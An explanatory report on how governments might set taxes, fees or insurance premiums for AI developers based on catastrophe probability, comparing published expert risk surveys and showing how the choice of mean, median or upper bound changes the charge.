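# Which estimate to use when charging AI developers for catastrophe risk

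## What would AI developers be charged for, and where does a risk estimate enter?

A catastrophe charge is a payment that an AI developer must make in advance for the risk that its systems cause a catastrophe. It can be a tax, a fee or a compulsory insurance premium. The catastrophes include a pandemic started with an AI system's help, a cyberattack that shuts down power grids, and a loss of human control over AI that could end in human extinction.

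A government that sets such a charge needs a probability for the catastrophe. Published estimates range from well under one percent to over half, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to test them against. The government therefore has to turn many conflicting estimates into one. That single probability is the charging figure, and the experts or models that supply the estimates form the panel.

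### Why payment after the event falls short

The ordinary legal remedy for harm is liability, which requires whoever causes the harm to compensate the victims. The prospect of paying also gives a company a reason to take care beforehand. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) starts from an idealised case in which a company expects to pay for all the harm it causes. Such a company spends on precautions until an extra dollar spent would prevent only a dollar of expected harm.

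AI developers need this pressure more than most manufacturers, because their customers bear only part of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the example of a rogue model attacking a company that neither built nor used it. The model's buyers have little reason to pay extra to prevent such an attack.

Liability deters a company less once the potential harm exceeds what the company owns. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that a court can rule against it but the victims cannot collect all they are owed. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and one of its models has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500 million because it can lose no more than its assets. Now suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion and halves the probability.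 It would reduce the expected harm to society by $5 billion but the developer's expected loss by only $250 million, so a developer that considers only its own finances will reject it.

In the worst case, an AI catastrophe would leave nobody alive to sue the developer. Governments often cover losses after a disaster when nobody else can, but Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that they too would be unable to pay damages for an existential catastrophe. A government could pay after a lesser disaster and probably would, because it cannot credibly promise to abandon victims or let a critical industry fail. Developers who expect a government rescue have even less reason to take care.

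US policy nevertheless relies on liability. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reported in October that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that this law may be too weak, and courts have yet to settle how much responsibility a model's developer shares with the business that deploys it.

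Some proposed laws would expand developers' liability, while others would limit it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make developers liable without proof of fault for harms such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield developers from some lawsuits over harms on a similar scale if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supports the Illinois bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

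The model bill would make it easier for victims to win lawsuits, but it would not require developers to hold insurance or set money aside. That may not matter much for harms near the bill's $1 billion threshold, since Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has already agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The lack of such a requirement matters much more for a trillion-dollar loss, which would far exceed Anthropic's revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

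The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extending liability further by having courts add punitive damages for smaller, payable harms that tend to accompany the uninsurable ones. This would charge developers for the larger risk through lawsuits they can survive. Trout objects that this use of punitive damages may violate the constitutional right to due process, that suitable smaller harms may be hard to find, and that the signal to developers would be noisy. The plan would also still require the disputed estimate, because courts and juries would have to judge how strongly a given small harm indicates a risk of catastrophe.

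### What developers and insurers say about cover

Insurance could in principle fill the gap, since an insurer's capital backs the company's own. But in October 2026 Anthropic warned of a catastrophe for which "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or the expertise. The warning appeared in its S-1, the document a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

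The company admitted more narrowly that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for liabilities from AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Companies have a legal motive to list every conceivable danger in such a filing, so the warnings are weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. They are better evidence about insurance cover, because Anthropic has tried to buy it. Its insurance did not fully cover even the copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

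Insurers seem to take the warning seriously. The cyber chief at the insurer Liberty called it "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*). Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers as pulling back from AI more generally and proposes four policy measures to help the United States build an AI insurance market. Governments have stepped in before where private cover fell short. Trout (2024) cites US government reinsurance for terrorism losses and the indemnity scheme for nuclear power operators.

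A private market for catastrophe cover might still form if the law forced developers to buy it. In the 2025 paper, Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders), which would cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Trout expects such an insurer to appear only under a carefully designed mandate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company employs Trout, which gives him a commercial interest in the question, though the company did not fund the research.

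### The formula

Economists call a tax Pigouvian, after the British economist Arthur Pigou, when it equals the cost that an activity imposes on other people. A factory that pays for the damage from each tonne of soot will cut its soot wherever cutting is cheaper than paying. With a catastrophe the damage may never occur, so the tax equals the expected damage:

charge = probability of the catastrophe × harm if it occurs

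For the developer in the earlier example, the charge is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Adopting the $2 billion safety measure halves the probability and cuts the charge to $5 billion, leaving the developer $3 billion better off. The charge creates this incentive only if it depends on what the developer does. A flat levy of $10 billion would raise the same money but give the developer no reason to adopt the measure.

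If ordinary liability stays in force, the developer already expects to pay the first $50 billion, so the charge should cover only the remaining $950 billion, which makes the charge $9.5 billion. When several kinds of disaster are possible, the charge is the sum of each one's probability times its harm.

The size of the harm is uncertain too, and the two uncertainties can compound each other. Suppose one expert estimates a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss and another estimates a 10% chance of a $10 trillion loss. Averaging the probabilities (5.5%) and the losses ($5.5 trillion) separately, then multiplying the two averages, gives a charge of about $303 billion. Multiplying each expert's probability by their loss first, then averaging the results, gives $505 billion. The second charge is higher because the expert who gives the higher probability also expects the larger loss.

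Extinction is even harder to value, since it has no agreed price. A legislature can set the value of the harm by convention, for instance by capping the amount used to calculate the charge. It would struggle to justify setting the probability by convention, because a probability is a claim about the world.

The form of the charge determines who estimates the probability of a catastrophe. The government estimates it for a tax, and the insurer does so for a premium. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues for catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The return investors demand on these bonds would reflect their estimate of the probability.

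### Does anyone levy such a charge?

No government appears to levy a charge based on the probability of an AI catastrophe as of December 2026. The best evidence is indirect. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed moves to tax AI up to the middle of the year, mostly in the United States, and the measures they describe rest on other things:

- Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax, payable in stock, on large AI companies, to start a public wealth fund.
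- Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental mitigation, with contributions from technology firms.
- Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax with attention to the energy that data centres use.
- Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use.

Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI developers impose on others. They also point out that taxes have a practical advantage in the United States, because Congress can pass major tax legislation by simple majority, while most other bills need enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

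Laws and bills aimed at catastrophe mostly use other tools. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. It caps penalties at $1 million per violation, regardless of expected harm. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that SB 53 does not focus on liability, unlike the bill Newsom vetoed a year earlier. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, would set up federal oversight of frontier AI. Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

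Developers have not asked for a charge either. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require testing, disclosure and outside evaluation, with penalties that rise with a company's global revenue. A developer would pay for breaking the rules or for deploying a model with inadequately mitigated risks, but not for the risk that remained after it complied.

### Trout's fee for each training run

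Trout's 2024 paper proposes a detailed design for a charge, called the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Developers would have to pay the government for promising to cover uninsurable losses from AI. Trout says the scheme can be seen as either government insurance or a Pigouvian tax.

Every developer that trains a model above a certain size would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, the number of calculations in the training run multiplied by a factor for how efficiently current algorithms use them. A developer that gets more capability out of the same hardware would therefore not pay a smaller fee.

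A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, would estimate how bad various disasters would be. The formula's probabilities would come from a regular survey, perhaps yearly, of public and private experts, including the developers who pay the fee. Trout's sample question is how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a given disaster within a given period. The scale of fees would then stay fixed until the next survey.

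Trout prefers a survey to an official estimate because developers know things about their systems that an agency would struggle to find out, and a survey lets them reveal what this information implies about the risk without handing it over. But developers also have an obvious motive to understate the risk, so Trout would make independent experts the large majority of respondents, reward honest answers through a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, and possibly ignore a developer's own answer when computing that developer's fee.

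The US government set its indemnity fees for nuclear plants by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator who ran a plant more safely paid the same fee, and could lower it only by designing a smaller plant. Trout instead wants AI developers' fees to track risk, and would spend some of the proceeds on safety research that helps developers reduce that risk.

If forty experts answer the survey question, the agency has forty probabilities, but the fee formula takes only one. Trout describes the scoring method as a way to extract and aggregate estimates but gives no rule for aggregating them. This would hardly matter if the answers were close together, but if they differed a hundredfold, the choice of rule could affect the fee more than anything else in the design.

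### Four candidates for the charging figure

Suppose a panel of five experts puts the probability of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The mean is the average, 12.6%, and most of it comes from the one expert at 50%. The median is the middle estimate, 2%, and would still be 2% if the most worried expert moved from 50% to 90%. An upper bound is a high estimate that the government chooses to be cautious, such as the highest on the panel (50%) or, on a larger panel, the value that 95% of the estimates do not exceed.

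The ambiguity-averse figure is the mean plus a margin for the experts' disagreement. Economists call a risk ambiguous when people do not know which probability is right, unlike a bet on roulette, where the odds are known. Many people will pay more to avoid an ambiguous risk than a known one with the same average probability. For this panel, the ambiguity-averse figure is above the mean of 12.6%, by an amount that depends on how much the decision-maker dislikes ambiguity. The margin would be zero if all five experts had said 12.6%.

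Three tests bear on which estimate to use. The first is the size of the charge, which on this panel is 25 times as large under the highest estimate as under the median. The second is how developers would behave, both in the precautions they take and in what they tell the panel, since a company whose charge depends on a survey has an interest in its result. The third is legitimacy, meaning whether a government could defend the figure to the companies that pay, to the courts and to the public that bears the risk.

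## How far apart are the published estimates, and do they measure the same thing?

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events) answer repeated waves of forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their estimates, from the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, of the probability that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert's estimate is 2% if AI progress is slow, so that AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. It is 10% if progress is rapid, so that AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

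The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster, defined as an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The Institute's summary reports medians but no means or percentiles, so it provides only one of the four candidates for the charging figure.

### Other surveys and named estimates

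*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports means from a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. In late 2025, 272 experts each rated the risks they knew best from a list of 24. The study defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts' mean probability of such an outcome by 2030 was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

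The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the dangerous-capabilities figure. That interval shows how precisely the sample estimates the average opinion. Individual experts may differ far more widely, so a government could not use 26.4% as a cautious upper bound.

People who work on threats to humanity's survival give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in that field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Disempowerment means humans survive but lose control of their future. Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The question did not name AI as the cause, so the answers may include some risk from nuclear war or pandemics.

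Many of the numbers in circulation still come from two older surveys. One is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent months debating existential risks in teams. The median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% among all the experts and 1% among superforecasters, as one of the organisers explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants last updated their forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

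The other is a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability of future AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their estimates had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Individuals' estimates attract more attention than any survey. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", in a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%, and a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of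 a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a range of 5% to 50%.

The most extreme estimates are much further apart. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", and some critics consider the numbers too unreliable for policy.

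| Who answered, and when | Event | By | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% | – |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% | – |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | – |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | – | 21.5% |
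| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No date | 5% | 16.2% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% | – |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% | – |

### Different events

Much of the range in this table comes from differences in the events being forecast rather than from disagreement. The LEAP experts gave a 62% probability by 2050 for the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For the catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, the same experts gave 1% by the same year if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Their probability for the smaller event is at least twelve times as high.

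The 62% also mostly reflects harms that a catastrophe charge would not need to cover. Fifty deaths is half the threshold in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, and a large developer could pay for an accident of that size from its own assets. If a government multiplied 62% by the cost of a global catastrophe, it would be using the probability of a different, much smaller event.

Estimates of "doom" also measure different outcomes. One summit attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance that AI would take over. Either figure could be quoted as his estimate of doom. Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" does not specify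 an event whose losses a government could estimate.

The Delphi figures raise a different difficulty, because the 24 risks overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. A government therefore could not set a total charge by multiplying probability by harm for each category and adding the results, because it could count some disasters more than once. Nor could it work out the chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

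### Different horizons and scenarios

The LEAP experts' median estimate for the same event ranges from 0.08% for 2030 with slow progress to 10% for 2100 with rapid progress. A developer charged on the higher estimate would pay 125 times as much as one charged on the lower, even though both estimates come from the same panel.

A charge levied before anyone knows how fast AI will progress would need to weight the scenarios by their likelihood. If rapid progress had a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, for example, the combined probability by 2100 would be 4%. This is only a rough guide, because it treats the two medians as one person's views and ignores anything between slow and rapid progress.

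Two estimates of 10% can also imply very different annual risks if they cover different periods. Hubinger's 10% covers a decade, or about 1% a year. The LEAP experts' 10% covers the rest of the century, or about 0.14% a year, even though their threshold of killing a tenth of humanity is much lower than Hubinger's threshold of killing everyone.

AI Impacts asked 1,321 AI researchers a question with no deadline, so their answers cannot yield a yearly rate without a further assumption. Other respondents, chosen at random, got a version limited to the next hundred years. Their median was also 5%, and their mean was 14.4%. The researchers may expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have given little thought to the deadline. If they gave it little thought, dividing their answers by a number of years would produce a figure that looks precise but has little basis.

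Some statements are conditional. Axios quotes Christiano as expecting people to lose control permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment". In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave a 50% chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence. A government would have to multiply such a figure by the probability that its condition is met before using it.

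### Who answers

The choice of respondents can matter as much as the choice of question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that used a slightly modified question from the 2023 survey of AI authors. The audience's mean was 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% for the AI authors. People who attend an evening on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. The gap may also reflect the changes to the question, which added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a free choice of number, and the more than two years between the surveys.

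Selection affects experts too. People who think the danger is tiny have little reason to make a career of reducing it, so the summit's 25% is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which gives AI risk a great deal of attention. That difference may explain some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts, although the experts also knew more about the subject.

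The 2023 survey was better protected against selection bias. AI Impacts invited every researcher it could reach from the six venues and did not mention risk in the invitation. About 95% of those who started answering finished, so few people can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer as the whole group, 5%.

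This is good evidence that a worried minority did not produce the median. It is weaker evidence about the mean, which such a minority can move much more easily. If one respondent in ten answered 70%, those answers alone would add seven percentage points to the mean.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI authors' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is misleading, because the models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys, and developers shaped their answers in training. Kauk concludes that the models are unlikely to be making independent judgments. Their 241 answers may therefore contain little more information than a few would, and a government that relied on the narrow spread would think the probability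 far more settled than it is.

### Disagreement within one question and one group

Estimates differ widely even when the event, the wording and the type of respondent are the same. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers from the 1,321 AI authors ranged from 0% to 70%. The summit attendees share a field and many of its assumptions, but their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

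Time and discussion do not seem to remove the disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters read background material and argued with one another for months. The middle 90% of their answers on extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

The cleanest comparison comes from *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 participants. The concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160. Confusion over the meaning of "doom" cannot explain the gap, because both groups used one detailed definition, which covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. But the ratio exaggerates the typical gap between experts, because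 the organisers picked people who disagreed about the danger.

Some of the spread among answers to the same question is still noise. In the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of the risk of human extinction from any cause was 5% when people answered in percentages, but below one in ten million when they answered in odds and were given examples of very unlikely events for comparison. Experts' answers probably depend less on the format, but few people have practice telling a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.001%, and a charge based on the first would be a hundred times larger.

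Experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on LEAP, divides the variation in experts' forecasts into disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert. Each made up roughly half of the variation across all the panel's questions. A survey that takes a single number from each expert records only the disagreement.

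It is often impossible to tell how much of the gap between two estimates reflects real disagreement about the risk. The LEAP experts gave at most a 25% chance, by 2031, to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance, by 2030, to harms on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion from just one of their 24 risks. The Delphi experts may be more worried, but the difference could also arise because their figure is a mean, LEAP's is a median, and only the Delphi figure includes intangible harms.

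### From a century's total to one developer's year

A developer would pay the charge for a limited period, such as a year, and only for its own systems. The government therefore needs the probability that this developer's models will cause a catastrophe in that period that would not have happened otherwise. None of these surveys included a question about that probability. Trout proposes a closer question, about a model trained with a given amount of compute.

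The simplest way to get from a long-run total to a yearly figure is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is P, and 74 years remain after 2026, the yearly probability r must satisfy:

(1 − r)^74 = 1 − P

The left side is the chance of 74 consecutive years without a catastrophe. When P is 10%, r is about 0.14%. When P is 2%, r is about 0.03%.

The LEAP experts' own answers do not fit a constant rate, because they also gave probabilities for 2030 and 2050. The same calculation for each interval gives these yearly rates:

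| AI progress | 2027–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 | Constant rate to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Rapid | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.11% | 0.14% |

These rates are approximate because the median expert for 2030 may not be the median expert for 2100. Even so, if progress is rapid, a charge at the constant rate would collect a little over half of what the experts' answers imply for the next four years, and too much after 2050. If progress is slow, the risk peaks in the middle period.

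The rate may also jump when developers release a new kind of system. GDN Online reported that Hubinger described the risk from existing models as "low" but worried about AI that might soon improve itself. If Hubinger is right, spreading the total evenly over time, at 1% a year, would overcharge developers for today's models and could greatly undercharge them for a self-improving system.

Dividing the yearly risk among developers is even harder. Splitting 0.14% equally among seven developers would charge each for 0.02%. But a company with the most capable model and weak safeguards surely adds more risk than a cautious company with a less capable model. An equal split would also have the same flaw as a flat levy, because a developer that halved its risk would keep only a seventh of the saving.

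Even if a government knew the total risk exactly, it might find no natural way to divide it among developers. Suppose two developers together create a 2% risk, mainly because each cuts corners to stay ahead of the other, and either one alone would create a 0.5% risk. Each then adds 1.5 percentage points, so their contributions sum to 3 points, more than the total risk. Suppose instead that the danger comes from criminals who could use either developer's model equally well, and that one model alone would leave the risk at 2%. Withdrawing just one model would then not reduce the risk, so a charge on the risk each developer adds would collect nothing.

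The Delphi experts assessed racing as a separate danger, giving a mean probability of 16.6% for a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030. They also estimated how much precautions would help, which is closer to what is needed to set a charge. With what Saeri and colleagues call pragmatic mitigations, their estimated probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. But that estimate covers the combined efforts of all organisations and governments, and each expert could imagine a different set of measures.

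## How much does the choice of figure change the charge?

Suppose nine experts estimate the chance that one developer's work will cause a $100 billion loss during the period the charge covers, and their answers are 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Suppose also that the victims could recover nothing through lawsuits, so the charge covers the whole loss. If they could recover half of it, every charge in the table would halve and the ratios between them would stay the same.

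| Charging figure | Probability | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.46% | $0.46 billion |
| Median | 0.5% | $0.5 billion |
| Mean without the top and bottom estimates | 3.95% | $3.95 billion |
| Mean | 9.7% | $9.7 billion |
| Second-highest estimate | 20% | $20 billion |
| Highest estimate | 60% | $60 billion |

The largest charge is 130 times the smallest, although both come from the same nine answers. An ambiguity-averse charge would be higher than the $9.7 billion charge based on the mean.

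The geometric mean of odds is an average based on the ratios between estimates instead of the differences. To compute it, the government converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.25. It then averages the natural logarithms of the nine odds, which gives −5.37, and converts this back to a probability, 0.46%. The result is close to this panel's median because the answers are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

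Anthropic's revenue was about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The charge based on the median would be about 3% of that, and the charge based on the mean about 60%. The highest charge would equal nearly three-quarters of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its November 2026 IPO, the largest ever, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

### How much depends on one expert

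The nine answers total 87.7 percentage points, and one expert's answer of 60% makes up 68% of that. Without this expert, the mean would fall from 9.7% to 3.5%, and the charge based on it would fall by more than $6 billion. The median would fall from 0.5% to 0.3%, halfway between the two middle answers of 0.1% and 0.5%. The charge based on the median would fall by only $0.2 billion, but that is a 40% cut, so even the median depends a good deal on who is invited when the panel is small.

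Removing the expert who said 0.001% would barely change the mean, raising it to 11%. But it would raise the median to 1.25% and more than double the geometric mean of odds, to about 1%.

The effects are different if an expert stays on the panel but changes an answer, perhaps to influence the charge. If the most worried expert went from 60% to 90%, the charge based on the mean would rise by $3.3 billion and the charge based on the median would not change. If the least worried expert went from 0.001% to one in a billion, the charge based on the mean would fall by about $111,000. The charge based on the geometric mean of odds would fall by almost two-thirds, because that estimate would drop from 0.46% to 0.17%.

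A government could try to limit such effects by dropping extreme answers before it takes the mean. Dropping one answer from each end gives 3.95%, dropping two gives 1.53%, and dropping three gives 0.87%. Dropping four leaves only the median, 0.5%. The charge therefore ranges from $9.7 billion with no trimming to $0.5 billion with the most. Trimming also affects the two ends unequally, since the first trim removes an answer of 60% from the top and one of 0.001% from the bottom.

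With a small panel, an upper bound can depend on how the percentile is calculated. If the 95th percentile is the lowest answer with at least 95% of the experts at or below it, it is 60% here. A method common in spreadsheet software interpolates between the two highest answers and gives 44%. The resulting charges differ by $16 billion.

### How the gap grows with disagreement

A simple formula gives the size of these gaps when the estimates are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, then:

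mean / median = exp(s²/2)

95th percentile / median = exp(1.645s)

The mean exceeds the median because multiplying an estimate by ten adds more than dividing it by ten subtracts. If three experts say 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the highest estimate is 9 percentage points above the median and the lowest is only 0.9 points below it, so the mean is 3.7%. The other formula uses 1.645 because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre.

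About two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of the centre, so when s is ln 10, or about 2.3, roughly two-thirds of the experts' estimates are within a factor of ten of the median. The table gives the ratios for this and other levels of disagreement.

| Two-thirds of experts are within a factor of | s | Mean / median | 95th percentile / median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
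| 5 | 1.61 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 14 | 44 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 89 | 138 |
| 30 | 3.40 | 325 | 269 |

When experts roughly agree, a government can choose the mean or the median without much effect on the charge. As their disagreement (s) increases, the ratio of the mean to the median grows very quickly, because the formula for the mean contains the square of s. Above s = 3.29, a few enormous estimates pull the mean above even the 95th percentile, so a government that chose the 95th percentile out of caution would collect less than if it had used the mean.

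However, the formula is reliable only if the median is so low, or the disagreement so modest, that almost none of the lognormal curve lies above 100%, the highest a probability can be. For the nine invented answers, whose logarithms have a standard deviation of about 3.6, the fitted curve has an impossible mean of about 290%. The panel's actual mean is only about 19 times its median.

At least half the panel is at or below the median m and nobody is above 100%, so the mean cannot be more than (1 + m)/2. This limits how much the choice between the mean and the median can matter. The mean could be up to about 100 times the median if the median is 0.5%, but no more than 2.5 times if the median is 25%.

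Published surveys have smaller gaps than the invented panel, partly for this reason. The mean was about three times the median among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, and less than one and a half times at the Summit on Existential Security. Using an upper bound would make more difference, since the 95th percentile of the AI researchers' answers was 14 times their median. But the probability that one developer causes a catastrophe in one year must be far lower than these long-run totals, so the ratios between estimates of it could be much larger.

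### Losses beyond any developer's means

If the possible loss is large enough, the developer cannot pay the charge whichever figure the government chooses. Suppose the nine experts gave the same answers about human extinction, and the government valued each life at $1 million. That is deliberately low by American standards, since the US Department of Transportation values preventing one expected death at $14.2 million. With 8 billion people alive, the loss would be $8,000 trillion, and the charge based on the median would be 0.5% of that, or $40 trillion.

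No company could pay this charge. It would be about two and a half times the combined market value of Apple ($5.1 trillion), Microsoft ($3.8 trillion), Nvidia ($3.6 trillion), SpaceX (about $1.95 trillion) and Anthropic (about $1.75 trillion), based on values reported by ABC News.

The next table applies the same nine answers to losses of different sizes, with lives again valued at $1 million each.

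| Loss | Median (0.5%) | Mean (9.7%) | Highest (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.7 billion | $60 billion |
| 1 million lives | $5 billion | $97 billion | $600 billion |
| 100 million lives | $500 billion | $9.7 trillion | $60 trillion |
| 8 billion lives | $40 trillion | $780 trillion | $4,800 trillion |

Anthropic's market value of $1.75 trillion is a generous upper limit on what a developer of its size could pay, because market value is not cash and such a charge would lower the share price. A charge based on the highest estimate reaches this limit when a catastrophe could kill about 3 million people, compared with 18 million for the mean and 350 million for the median.

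The choice of figure therefore matters most for disasters that kill between about 3 million and 350 million people, where it can determine whether the developer gets a very large bill or has to shut down. Above 350 million deaths, the charge amounts to a ban under all three figures. For extinction, any figure above about 0.02% would amount to a ban.

Realistic figures for one developer in one year might be below that level. If seven developers equally shared the yearly risk implied by the LEAP experts' estimates to 2100, and the government valued 800 million lives (a tenth of humanity) at $1 million each, each developer would owe about $31 billion a year with slow AI progress and $160 billion with rapid progress. Anthropic's revenue, at its pace in the first half of 2026, would just cover the smaller charge but only a fifth of the larger one, so the choice of figure could still matter in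 this range. Both charges would be 14 times as large if the government used the Department of Transportation's value per life.

### What society should be willing to pay

A charge can fairly measure the harm even if it is too large to pay. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, the United States could justify spending 5% of its GDP each year to reduce it. For comparison, the country gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%.

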